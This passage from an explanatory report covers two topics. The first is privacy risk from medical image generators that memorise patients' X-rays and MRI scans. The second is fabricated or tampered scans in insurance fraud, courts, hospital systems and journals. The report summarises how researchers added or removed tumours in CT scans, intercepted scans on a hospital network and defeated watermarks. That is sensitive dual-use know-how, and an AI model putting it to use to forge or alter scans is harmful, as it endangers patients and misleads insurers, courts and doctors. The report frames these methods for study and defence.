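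so the images most likely to have produced the noisy latent $x_t$ count most. Suppose there are only two training images, each a single number, 0.8 and −0.8. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, a noisy value of 0.34 gives them weights of 77% and 23%, and the best prediction is a blend, 0.43. Near the end, at $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$, a noisy value of 0.7 gives the first image practically all the weight, and the prediction is 0.8. A network that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore end every run with a copy of a training image.

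Real networks produce new images because they don't fit the training data perfectly, and a closer fit makes copying more likely. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) lists small datasets, large networks and long training among the causes. Duplicates are another, since an image that appears ten times counts ten times in training. Models that take a prompt also memorise more than models that don't, presumably because a distinctive prompt can single out one image. Scardace and colleagues deliberately built a generator that copied brain scans by duplicating training images up to 15 times, training for longer and giving every scan its own prompt with an ID number.

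Prompts from MIMIC-CXR can be distinctive too. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, measured how much each prompt changed the noise prediction of RadEdit, an X-ray generator, compared with empty text. When a prompt changed the prediction a lot, RadEdit generated almost the same X-ray whatever the starting noise. In the top 1% of prompts, the underscores that replace identifying words in the reports consistently had the largest effect. Deleting the underscores or replacing them with random words or numbers made the images only slightly more varied, raising the average distance between 50 images from one prompt from 0.38 to between 0.42 and 0.45. Dutt suggests that the underscores act as a key to particular images, but they occur in 21,373 different prompts, so they can't identify an image without the words around them. Near-identical outputs also only suggest memorisation, and confirming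 it requires finding the training image they resemble.

### The CheXGenBench test

Dutt later led CheXGenBench, a comparison of 11 generators that included a privacy test. The team took 2,000 X-rays from the training set, gave each generator the matching prompts, and made ten images per prompt with different starting noise. A matching network then estimated the probability that each image and the real X-ray came from the same patient. Only the highest of the ten scores counted, and a score above 0.85 was classed as high risk.

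The network's design comes from Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification*. They trained it on pairs of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and it relies mostly on the shape of the ribs and lungs. On new patients, it distinguished same-patient pairs from different-patient pairs with an AUROC of 0.994. One version still recognised 86% of same-patient pairs taken 12 years apart.

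| Generator | Training | Match with prompt | Average of best scores | Cases above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All parameters | 0.326 | 0.572 | 24.9% |
| Sana | All parameters | 0.695 | 0.551 | 22.1% |
| RadEdit | Used as released | 0.677 | 0.481 | 19.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Small add-on | 0.044 | 0.365 | 11.8% |
| Lumina 2.0 | Small add-on | 0.121 | 0.513 | 11.2% |
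| Flux.1-Dev | Small add-on | 0.036 | 0.404 | 9.8% |

For every generator, between 10% and 25% of cases were above the threshold. Pairs of real X-rays taken of the same patient at different times scored 0.59 on average, close to the averages for Sana and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Dutt and colleagues conclude that an average synthetic image carries a re-identification risk similar to that of a real X-ray. They also report that images showing disease were riskier than healthy ones, but give no figures for the difference.

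### What two different patients would score

The test lacks a control that would show how often the network matches X-rays of two different people. Packhäuser and colleagues' version wrongly matched 1.8% of such pairs from the NIH and 3.7% of pairs from CheXpert, a California dataset it had not trained on. Taking the best of ten images multiplies the chances of a mistake. If the network wrongly matches a share $f$ of pairs and the ten images are independent, the share of cases with at least one false match is

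$$1-(1-f)^{10}$$

This gives 17% for an error rate of 1.8% and 31% for 3.7%. A generator that had memorised nothing could therefore produce results like those in the table. The true number of false matches is probably lower, because 0.85 is a strict threshold and ten images from one prompt resemble each other.

Flux can serve as a rough control in the table, because its images had almost no relation to their prompts and a prompt could hardly have steered it towards one patient's X-ray. Still, 9.8% of its cases were above the threshold, which a false-match rate of only 1% would explain. If false matches account for the same share of cases for every generator, up to 15 percentage points of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 24.9% could be real matches.

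The comparison with 0.59 has a similar weakness, because 0.59 is an average over single pairs, while the synthetic figures are averages of the highest of ten scores. Suppose a pair of X-rays from two strangers has a 90% chance of scoring 0.1 and a 10% chance of scoring 0.6. Single pairs would average 0.15, but the highest of ten would average 0.43. The scores of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 suggest that the floor for this test is near 0.4 rather than zero. An average of 0.59 is also low for real pairs from one patient, given that Packhäuser and colleagues' network recognised 93% of such pairs, so the network may have worked less well on these X-rays.

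A direct control would replace the ten generated images with X-rays of ten other patients who have the same findings. The findings need to match because the generator received the patient's own report. If the report describes a large left effusion, the real and generated images will both show one, and a network that relies partly on the effusion will rate them as similar even if they look like two different people. This could also explain why diseased images seemed riskier.

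In *Privacy Distillation*, Fernandez, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) found some evidence for both explanations. They trained a matching network of the same design on MIMIC-CXR, where it classified 99.16% of pairs correctly, and tested it on 40,000 images generated from 400 training prompts. Of the ten prompts whose images matched most often, nine described collapsed lung tissue, effusion or lung opacity, and the network relied most on the diseased areas. Fernandez and colleagues think the generator had memorised how disease looked in particular patients, but the network may have matched the disease rather than the patient.

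Only 1.5% to 2.2% of the synthetic images matched the real X-ray paired with the prompt. These rates are closer to the CheXGenBench results than they appear, since a rate of 2.2% per image would produce at least one match in about 20% of cases if ten images were generated for each. They are also not far above the network's error rate of 0.84%.

The test also covers a narrow situation, since someone has to type a prompt from the training data and few outsiders have a hospital's reports. But it compared each generated image only with the X-ray paired with its prompt, so it would miss a copy of any other patient's X-ray.

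### Studies that measured copying against unseen patients

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained generators that take no prompt and made as many images as there were training scans. They then trained a separate network to detect copies, including rotated or flipped ones. As a control, they used a held-out set of real scans to set the threshold, and counted a generated image as a copy only if it was closer to a training scan than 95% of the nearest held-out scans were. The ranges in the table cover two generators.

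| Scans | Training scans | Training scans memorised | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8% to 30.8% | 37.3% to 51.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2% to 48.2% | 76.1% to 87.4% |

When Dar and colleagues ran the same check on scans that the generator had never seen, the check wrongly flagged 5.9% of the X-rays and 2.2% of the brain scans, so most of the copying detected in these experiments was real. Two experts also examined 50 of the synthetic X-rays flagged as copies. Each rejected six and rated most of the others as copies with small differences, such as missing vessels or wires. One expert rated six as exact copies, and the other rated 13 as exact.

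These generators were trained in conditions that made memorisation unusually likely. The X-ray model was trained on each image about 3,000 times, compared with 20 times for the models trained for CheXGenBench, which also had far more training images. When Dar and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 X-rays for less time, its measured memorisation rate was 5.7%, no higher than the detector's false-positive rate. The high rates are a warning for a hospital that trains a generator on a thousand of its own MRI scans, but they are weak evidence about generators trained briefly on all of MIMIC-CXR.

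Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023), in *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, found the same effect of dataset size in brain MRI. For each of 1,000 synthetic images, they identified the training image that correlated with it most strongly, and they used real test images as a baseline. The diffusion model's images were closer to the training data than those of StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, and closer still when the training set was smaller. They reported an average correlation rather than the share of patients copied, so their results can't be compared directly with Dar and colleagues' figures.

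Cho, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *MediSyn*, trained a text-guided generator on 1.26 million medical images and compared 1,000 of its chest CT images with their nearest training images. None was close enough to meet their threshold for possible copying. But they found the nearest images with BiomedCLIP, which Scardace and colleagues consider poorly suited to detecting copied anatomy. Cho and colleagues then compared pixels, which can miss a slightly shifted copy and would miss a new picture of a real patient.

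### Remedies and their price

Removing exact duplicates from the training data can reduce memorisation without losing any information. Deciding what to do with several X-rays of one patient is harder. Keeping only one per patient would shrink MIMIC-CXR to about a sixth of its size, and a smaller dataset itself encourages memorisation.

The more detailed prompts that improved image quality in CheXGenBench also improved privacy, perhaps because they lack some of the risky markers. Stable Diffusion 1.4's average matching score fell from 0.725 to 0.539 with these prompts. The same matching network produced both scores, so its errors can't easily explain the drop. This is some of the best evidence that generators trained on the original text memorise patients.

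Altering the training images also reduces memorisation, but it can introduce errors. When Dar and colleagues randomly flipped and slightly rotated their X-rays, the share memorised fell from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the false-alarm rate. Some of the resulting images lost wires or had a blurred "L" marker. A flip also moves the heart to the wrong side of the chest and turns a left effusion into a right one, so a text-guided generator would learn the wrong meaning of "left".

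Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) trains only a small add-on to the model, which leaves less room to store individual patients' scans. For a weight matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, an add-on of rank 32 has 64,000 numbers to train instead of a million. In CheXGenBench, the three generators trained this way had the fewest high-risk cases. However, they hardly followed their prompts, so they lost most of their usefulness, and a model that ignores its prompt would do well on this test even if it copied other patients' scans.

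Generated images can be filtered to remove those that match real patients. Fernandez and colleagues made ten images per prompt, discarded any that matched the real patient, and trained a second generator only on the remaining image that best fitted each prompt. The matching rate fell from 4.24% to 1.34%. A disease classifier trained on the second generator's images had an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.830 for the first generator's images and 0.863 for real X-rays. But the same network filtered the images and measured the matching rate, so any copies it can't recognise would not be counted.

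A filter that protects everyone must compare each image with the whole training set, which is much harder than judging one pair. With a false-match rate of 1.8%, an image that shows no real patient would still match 180 of 10,000 patients. In *LCMem*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) set each detector's threshold so that it rejected only 5% of images of new people, and averaged the results over five datasets, two of them chest X-rays. Matching networks like the one in CheXGenBench then found at most 7% of the pairs that showed the same person. Their own detector found up to half of those pairs, and about 70% of copies that had been blurred, rotated or otherwise altered. To catch at least 96.6% of altered copies in both X-ray datasets, it had to reject 90% of new images, so a hospital would have to generate ten images for each one it kept. The remaining images would be those least like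 any real patient in the training set, so they may represent patients poorly.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. A training method $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon=1$, adding a woman's X-ray makes any outcome, including a model that draws her chest, at most about 2.7 times as likely. Engineers achieve this by capping each image's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

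Differential privacy protects patients with several images less well if each image counts as a separate record. MIMIC-CXR has almost six images per patient on average. For a patient with six, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes 6, which means their images could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 400. The noise added for privacy also makes the generated images worse. Fernandez and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the method worked only for small networks and produced much worse images, and Dombrowski and colleagues still call it impractical at high resolution.

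### Health-privacy law

No law sets a score above which a synthetic scan counts as a patient's data. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, and gives them two ways to treat data as de-identified. Under Safe Harbor, they remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to generative models.

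A generator trained on Safe Harbor data may still reproduce a patient's scan. Tonekaboni and colleagues write that evidence of this could undermine a hospital's claim to have no actual knowledge that the data could identify patients, although how the rule applies to AI models is uncertain. A hospital using Safe Harbor therefore has a reason not to test for memorisation, because the test might give it that knowledge. Under Expert Determination, it has a reason to run the test, because the expert needs evidence that the risk is small.

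Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if anyone could reasonably link it to a person. A generated scan can therefore be personal data even without a name attached, in which case the stricter rules for health data apply. The EU AI Act adds duties to manage risk but sets no threshold for memorisation.

Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a company whose brain MRI generator, asked for an ordinary T1 image, returns a near-copy of a European patient's scan. The company that trained the model was responsible for preventing this. A stranger would learn little from the scan alone, but the risk grows if people know that the training scans came from one hospital's tumour clinic. Anyone who confirmed that a particular woman's scan was among them would then learn that she had been examined or treated for a tumour, even if the generated image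 showed a healthy brain.

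## Fabricated scans in fraud, hospital systems and science

A fabricated scan does harm by misleading someone who acts on it, such as an insurer, judge, doctor or journal editor. In 2025 and 2026, courts and journals confirmed that people had used generative AI to forge or alter medical certificates, photographs and videos. There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases from those years in which someone used an AI-generated X-ray or MRI scan to deceive. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because successful forgeries would not be reported.

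### Insurance claims and lawsuits

The closest case is from South Korea, where in December 2025 a Busan court sentenced a man in his twenties to two years in prison for insurance fraud. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*, he uploaded a photo of a real hospital certificate to ChatGPT and asked it to change the admission and discharge dates to show a longer stay. ChatGPT returned a file describing a hospital stay for repeated fainting and dizziness. He also forged papers for an acquaintance's supposed football injury, and collected 150 million won (about $100,000) in 11 payouts over about a year. The insurers paid based on the certificates, so he did not need a fake X-ray.

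In June 2026, South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced it had found new schemes involving AI-generated medical records, including diagnostic reports (The Korea Times, 2026). Insurers struggle to check these records because hospitals generally can't share them with a third party without the patient's consent. A forged radiology report would be easier to make than a forged scan and just as hard to check.

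Some of the large fraud figures in news coverage include much more than AI-related fraud. The British insurer Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026), but that total includes every kind of suspected fraud. eWeek adds that Aviva reported more claims with AI-generated images, mainly in motor insurance.

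The use of fabricated scans in lawsuits is still mostly hypothetical. Mickael Tordjman, who led the reader study with GPT-4o's X-rays, warned in RSNA's press release that a fabricated fracture could support a fraudulent claim. So far, courts have caught other kinds of AI forgery. In the Californian case Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness's face in a video barely moved and that her mannerisms seemed to repeat. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, describe it as apparently one of the first times that a US court received a deepfake as genuine evidence and recognised it as fake. In China, a woman gave a court a photograph that still had the words "Doubao AI generated" in the corner, referring to a Chinese chatbot. The judge rejected the photograph and reprimanded her, according to news reports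 collected in OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025).

Both forgeries had flaws that a layperson could see. An X-ray made from a real scan may have none, since radiologists caught only about a third of such images in Wang and colleagues' study. But a court can check an X-ray without judging it by eye. Someone who claims a broken leg must say which hospital took the image, and the court can ask that hospital for the original.

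### Altered scans in hospital systems

An intruder could also alter a real patient's scan inside the hospital before a doctor reads it. Tordjman raises this danger too, but nobody has publicly confirmed such an attack on a patient. The main evidence for this danger is an experiment in *CT-GAN* (Mirsky and colleagues, 2019), which used a generative adversarial network to add or remove lung tumours in CT scans.

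Three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience each diagnosed 80 complete scans, spending about ten minutes on each. They didn't know the purpose of the experiment or that anyone had altered some of the scans. The table combines their diagnoses, counted by patient.

| Scan | Readings | Radiologist found cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | 30 | 0 |
| Cancer, unaltered | 30 | 29 |
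| Healthy, cancer added | 90 | 89 |
| Cancer, with the tumours removed | 90 | 9 |

The radiologists were almost perfect on unaltered scans but almost always wrong on altered ones. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. An AI program that had won a $1 million contest for diagnosing lung cancer did no better. It classified all 30 added cancers as real and missed 26 of the 30 removed ones.

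Mirsky and colleagues report success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer to scans and 95.8% for removing it. Their per-patient counts match the first figure if the AI program's readings are included (119 of 120), but give only 89% for removal (107 of 120). Counting individual tumours raises the removal rate to about 95%.

The radiologists then learned of the attack and examined 20 more scans to find the altered ones. Adding cancer still succeeded 70% of the time, and removing it succeeded 90% of the time. They recognised two removals in 30 judgements on places where a tumour had been. They also suspected a removal in five of 23 unaltered places.

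The study had only three readers, all fairly junior. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely with each other. Their agreement shows that the altered scans misled all of them in the same way, but more experienced radiologists might still have done better. Outside an experiment, a doctor can also look at the patient's earlier scans, and a biopsy would usually expose an added tumour. A removed tumour is more dangerous because nothing prompts a second look, as with a lesion erased in sequence completion.

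With a hospital's permission, the team also showed that it could intercept scans of a medical dummy on the hospital's internal network. The archive software had more than 2,000 installations, and its supplier told the team that customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was not common practice. Hospitals may have improved since 2019, but encryption is the most basic protection against this kind of tampering.

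### Invented figures and contaminated datasets

In the clearest recent case in a medical journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published a photograph in April 2026 of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man exposed to a forest fire, with a tape measure above the casts. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research, pointed out that the numbers on the tape were out of order. The two doctors who had submitted the photograph admitted using AI to move the tape and retracted the photograph 11 days after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026). They maintain that they changed no clinical information, and have sent the journal their raw images. The case therefore confirms an AI alteration but not an invented finding. *AI images are more convincing than ever* (Li, 2026) also discusses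 two papers with AI-made figures that journals retracted in 2024.

Journals have caught few such figures, and experts may be missing others. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, a study cited in news coverage in October 2026, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 genuine images from 16 published studies and asked ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI's image generator, to reverse the result in each. The images were western blots, which show proteins as dark bands, and photographs of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. A typical instruction was to keep the background and reverse the trend in the protein. Each forgery took five to ten attempts on average, and the team discarded the failures.

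The team then showed all 104 images to 24 researchers with PhDs and more than five years' experience, who regularly review papers with such figures. The researchers labelled 38.5% of both the forged and the genuine images as fake, so their labels did not distinguish the two. The forgeries were the best of several attempts, so the result applies to forgers who make some effort, the case that matters most to journals.

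The study included no X-rays or MRI scans. Radiologists did somewhat better than chance on synthetic X-rays, perhaps because a chest X-ray has more detail for a generator to get wrong than a western blot does. AI-generated microscope images are also hard to detect. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article on materials science, cites a survey in which 250 scientists judged real and AI-generated microscope images and experts were right 40% to 51% of the time.

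Synthetic scans can also contaminate research datasets without anyone intending harm. Wang and colleagues warn that unlabelled synthetic X-rays could end up in collections that researchers take to be real. MIMIC-CXR is safe from this because its images are older than text-to-image generators, but collections that accept uploads or gather images from the web are not.

A few synthetic images could distort a test of diagnostic software. Suppose a test set has 50 X-rays with a pneumothorax, and a classifier that relies on chest tubes finds 60% of the real ones. If ten of the 50 came from a generator that always draws a tube, the classifier would find all ten and 24 of the other 40. Researchers would measure a sensitivity of 68% instead of 60% and have no reason to doubt it.

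### How much AI changes

According to RSNA (2026), an editorial in the journal *Radiology* that accompanied Tordjman's study cautioned that fabricated images are not new, but are easier to make now that generative AI is widely available.

Thomas O'Lear, who ran a portable X-ray company in Ohio, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2022 and had to repay $1,989,490, according to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *President Of Radiology Services Company Sentenced To 15 Years In Prison*, 2022). During an audit, O'Lear covered up false claims by forging order forms, radiology reports and X-rays. AuntMinnie's *President of Ohio portable x-ray firm gets 15-year prison term* quotes the finding that the same image had been used repeatedly for different patients. The journal *Medicine* published a fake report about a man whose heart was in his abdomen, with an X-ray taken from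 a decade-old April Fools' joke. One author has since admitted the report was fake, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*.

| Case | What was false | Made or altered with AI | X-ray or MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Lear, Ohio | X-rays, order forms and reports | No | Yes |
| "Tin Man" case report | X-ray figure | No | Yes |
| Insurance fraud, Busan | Hospital certificates | Yes | No |
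| Mendones, California | Video of a witness | Yes | No |
| Chinese court case | Photograph | Yes | No |
| NEJM picture | Position of a tape measure | Yes | No |

Some of these cases involved forged X-rays and others involved AI, but none involved X-rays forged with AI. Health insurers still seem to worry about older methods of faking scans as well. China's national medical insurer and the Guangxi regional government held a contest in 2026 for AI that checks scans, including whether they are authentic, according to the organising committee's invitation to universities (2026). Entrants had to tell scans of people from scans of dummies and find duplicate submissions and spliced images.

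However, the editorial understates how much generators weaken the search for duplicate images. Investigators could prove that O'Lear's X-rays were false because the same picture kept turning up, and the "Tin Man" figure had an original that people could find. A generator can produce a new chest image for every invented patient, which leaves no duplicate to find. Generated images are also more convincing than crude copies. When Mirsky and colleagues used software to paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, a radiologist recognised all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Generators therefore bring in more forgers by lowering the cost of forgery, and they also defeat the check that caught some earlier ones.

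### Detection software

An automated detector scores how likely an image is to be AI-generated. A high score is statistical evidence, not proof, and that evidence is weaker the more often the detector wrongly flags genuine images.

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 blots from ChatGPT 4 and 48 genuine ones. Is It AI? caught 95.8% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 45.8% of the genuine blots. Hive Moderation caught 18.8% of the fakes and Illuminarty caught 70.8%. As with the X-rays that radiologists flag, most of the flagged blots would be genuine if fakes were rare. If 1% of a journal's blots were fake, only about 2% of those that Is It AI? flagged would be fake.

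Luo and colleagues gave their 104 images to three commercial detectors, two of which were also in Gosselin's test. AI or Not had an AUROC of 0.790 and Is It AI had 0.733, while Illuminarty's 0.485 was no better than guessing. The team found no threshold that a journal could use routinely.

Detectors fail on new generators because they learn the traces of the ones they trained on. A detector trained on GPT-4o's X-rays might learn to look for very smooth bones, and would then miss images from a generator that draws bone texture well. Similarly, in Tordjman's study, GPT-4o was better at recognising its own X-rays than RoentGen's. Detectors designed for ordinary photographs can also fail on scans. Mirsky and colleagues found that a method that recognises a camera's noise pattern did not work on their altered CT scans without adaptation, because the calculation that builds a CT image changes the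 noise.

Researchers are building detectors specifically for medical images. Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, collected AI-generated images from six types of medical imaging and report that their detector beat both earlier methods and human experts. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, built a benchmark of about 90,000 images with realistic edits to lesions and trained a model that locates the suspicious area, then explains its judgement. Such tools should do better on scans than a general detector. The most important test is on images from a generator released after the detector's training ended, and a hospital that relies on a detector would have to repeat that test with every important new generator.

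Journals also use software such as Imagetwin and Proofig to look for duplicated, flipped or spliced figures, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. These tools would suit a case like O'Lear's, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy for them to match.

### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image that software can read but people can't see. A company can put one into everything its generator produces, which makes it possible to recognise the output later. Suppose the pattern stores 48 bits (ones and zeros), and the software recognises an image as marked if at least 41 bits are right. An unmarked image gets each bit right half the time by chance, so the probability that it passes is

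$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{k=41}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\approx 3\times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in three million. Finding the watermark is therefore very strong evidence that the image came from that generator, far stronger than a detector's score.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a scan is genuine. A forger can use an open model such as RoentGen, which anyone can run without adding a watermark. Blurring, shrinking or redrawing an image can also damage the watermark. If an average of 36 of its 48 bits still match, the software will usually treat the image as unmarked. Someone who learns how to copy the watermark could also add it to a genuine X-ray to make the scan look fake.

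Hospitals could also watermark genuine scans. Tordjman and colleagues recommend embedding the owner's identity in the image. Mirsky and colleagues describe fragile watermarks, which break where someone alters the image, showing where the change was made. But they found no medical device that used watermarks, possibly because the added noise could interfere with diagnosis.

### Signatures at the moment of capture

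A cryptographic signature adds nothing to the picture. When the scanner saves an image, its software calculates a hash $h$, a number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. It then combines the hash with a private key $d$, which only the scanner holds, to make a signature $s$. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public numbers $e$ and $n$. In one common scheme,

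$$s=h^{d}\bmod n,\qquad h=s^{e}\bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. With toy values of $n=33$, $d=7$ and $e=3$, a hash of 4 gives a signature of 16, because $4^7=16{,}384$ leaves a remainder of 16. To check it, the viewer's software calculates $16^3=4{,}096$, which leaves 4, the hash of the untouched file. If someone adds a tumour and the hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4 and the software reports a mismatch. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out $d$ from $e$ and $n$ in practice.

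A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file. Tordjman and colleagues want each signature to identify the technologist as well. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports signatures, and some suppliers of archive software offered them in 2019. Mirsky and colleagues consider signatures the best way to detect tampering, but they had not seen a hospital use them.

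Signatures can fail in several ways. A thief who copies the key can sign anything. Malicious software on the scanner's computer can alter an image before the scanner signs it. A dishonest clinic can scan a healthy employee under a patient's name and get a valid signature on a genuine image of the wrong person, as O'Lear might have done with modern equipment. Harmless changes also invalidate signatures, so a hospital that removes a patient's name for research or converts the file to an ordinary picture has to sign it again or lose the proof.

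A missing signature doesn't show that an image is fake, because most genuine scans don't have one either. Let $p$ be the share of fake images, $q$ the share of genuine ones with a signature, and assume that forgers can't sign. Then the share of unsigned images that are fake is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

If one image in 1,000 is fake and no scanner signs its images, an unsigned image has a 0.1% chance of being fake, the same as any other. If 90% of genuine images are signed, the chance rises to 1%. It reaches 50% only when 99.9% of genuine images are signed. Until then, an insurer that rejected every unsigned X-ray would mostly punish honest patients, especially those whose hospitals use older machines.

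### File records and archive audits

Each DICOM file has a header that records the image's origin, including the machine's maker and serial number, the date, and whether the image is an original or derived from another. The standard also has an optional field, Synthetic Data, to record whether some or all of the content is artificial. If developers filled it in, researchers could easily remove synthetic X-rays from a dataset. Using this field is probably the best remedy for accidental contamination. It would not stop fraud, since anyone with free software can edit an unsigned header, and saving the image as a JPG or PNG file normally discards the header.

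An archive audit compares stored images with other records. Software can compare each file's hash with a copy that the hospital recorded when the image arrived, and staff can check that the scanner's own log shows an examination of that patient at that time. A match is good evidence that nobody has changed the file since it reached the archive. Spot checks are not enough, however. If an intruder has altered five of 100,000 scans, an audit of 1,000 random ones has only a 5% chance of including any of the five:

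$$1-(1-0.00005)^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

The comparison therefore has to cover every file, ideally when a doctor opens it, because the patient may already have been treated by the time of an audit a month later. The comparison can't detect changes made before the image arrived, and an insider who can edit the recorded hashes can hide later changes.

Insurers can also check claims without judging the image. In *The Emerging Risk of AI Enabled Healthcare Fraud*, Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers verify the identity of patients and providers, treat each claim as fraudulent until proven valid, and use AI to look for unusual patterns before paying. Outlook Money reports that teams at a hackathon on public health insurance in India showed prototypes that check whether X-rays, MRI and CT scans fit the diagnosis and treatment. A good forger would make the scan fit, so checking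 with the hospital is a stronger test, but it delays honest claims.

### Labelling rules and journal policies

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. It also requires people who use AI professionally to produce a deepfake, a picture that falsely appears genuine, to disclose that it is artificial. The Act set both duties to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving companies more time to mark the output of generators already on the market.

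The Act leaves gaps for medical images. Its duties for users don't cover people acting privately, so a patient who forges an X-ray at home for an insurance claim probably breaks only fraud law. The Act also exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, which may include some X-ray generators. The marking duty doesn't apply to standard editing that leaves the content largely unchanged, and it is unclear whether that exception covers software that predicts a missing MRI sequence.

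China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Services that generate images must add a visible label where viewers could otherwise mistake the content for real, and a hidden one in the file's data that identifies the provider. A user can ask for a version without the visible label but must then accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The rules also forbid removing labels maliciously. The visible label helped in the Chinese court case because the forger had left it in place, but cropping the corner would have removed it.

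Medical journals rely mostly on researchers to be honest about using AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, asks researchers to disclose any use of AI and holds them responsible for the result. Some publishers also restrict AI-generated images. Under policies in force in 2025, the *Science* journals did not accept them without an editor's permission, and Elsevier, which publishes several radiology journals, did not let researchers create or alter figures with generative AI unless the AI was part of the research method. Papers about synthetic scans need that exception, so a ban on all AI images would not work in radiology.

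Luo and colleagues propose that journals require the original, uncropped images, check for missing file data, and ask reviewers to look for biological impossibilities rather than signs of editing. Requiring originals would make cheating harder, but a forger could generate those too, and file data is as easy to fake as a DICOM header. For an X-ray or MRI scan, a journal could instead ask the hospital to confirm, without revealing the patient's name, that the original is in its archive.

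Radiology's professional bodies have done less than the publishers. The researchers behind one study recommended the watermarks and signatures described in RSNA's press release, but no hospital has to adopt them. Policies also work only if people know about them. The doctors who moved the tape measure wrote in their retraction notice that they had not known the journal's rules on altering images.
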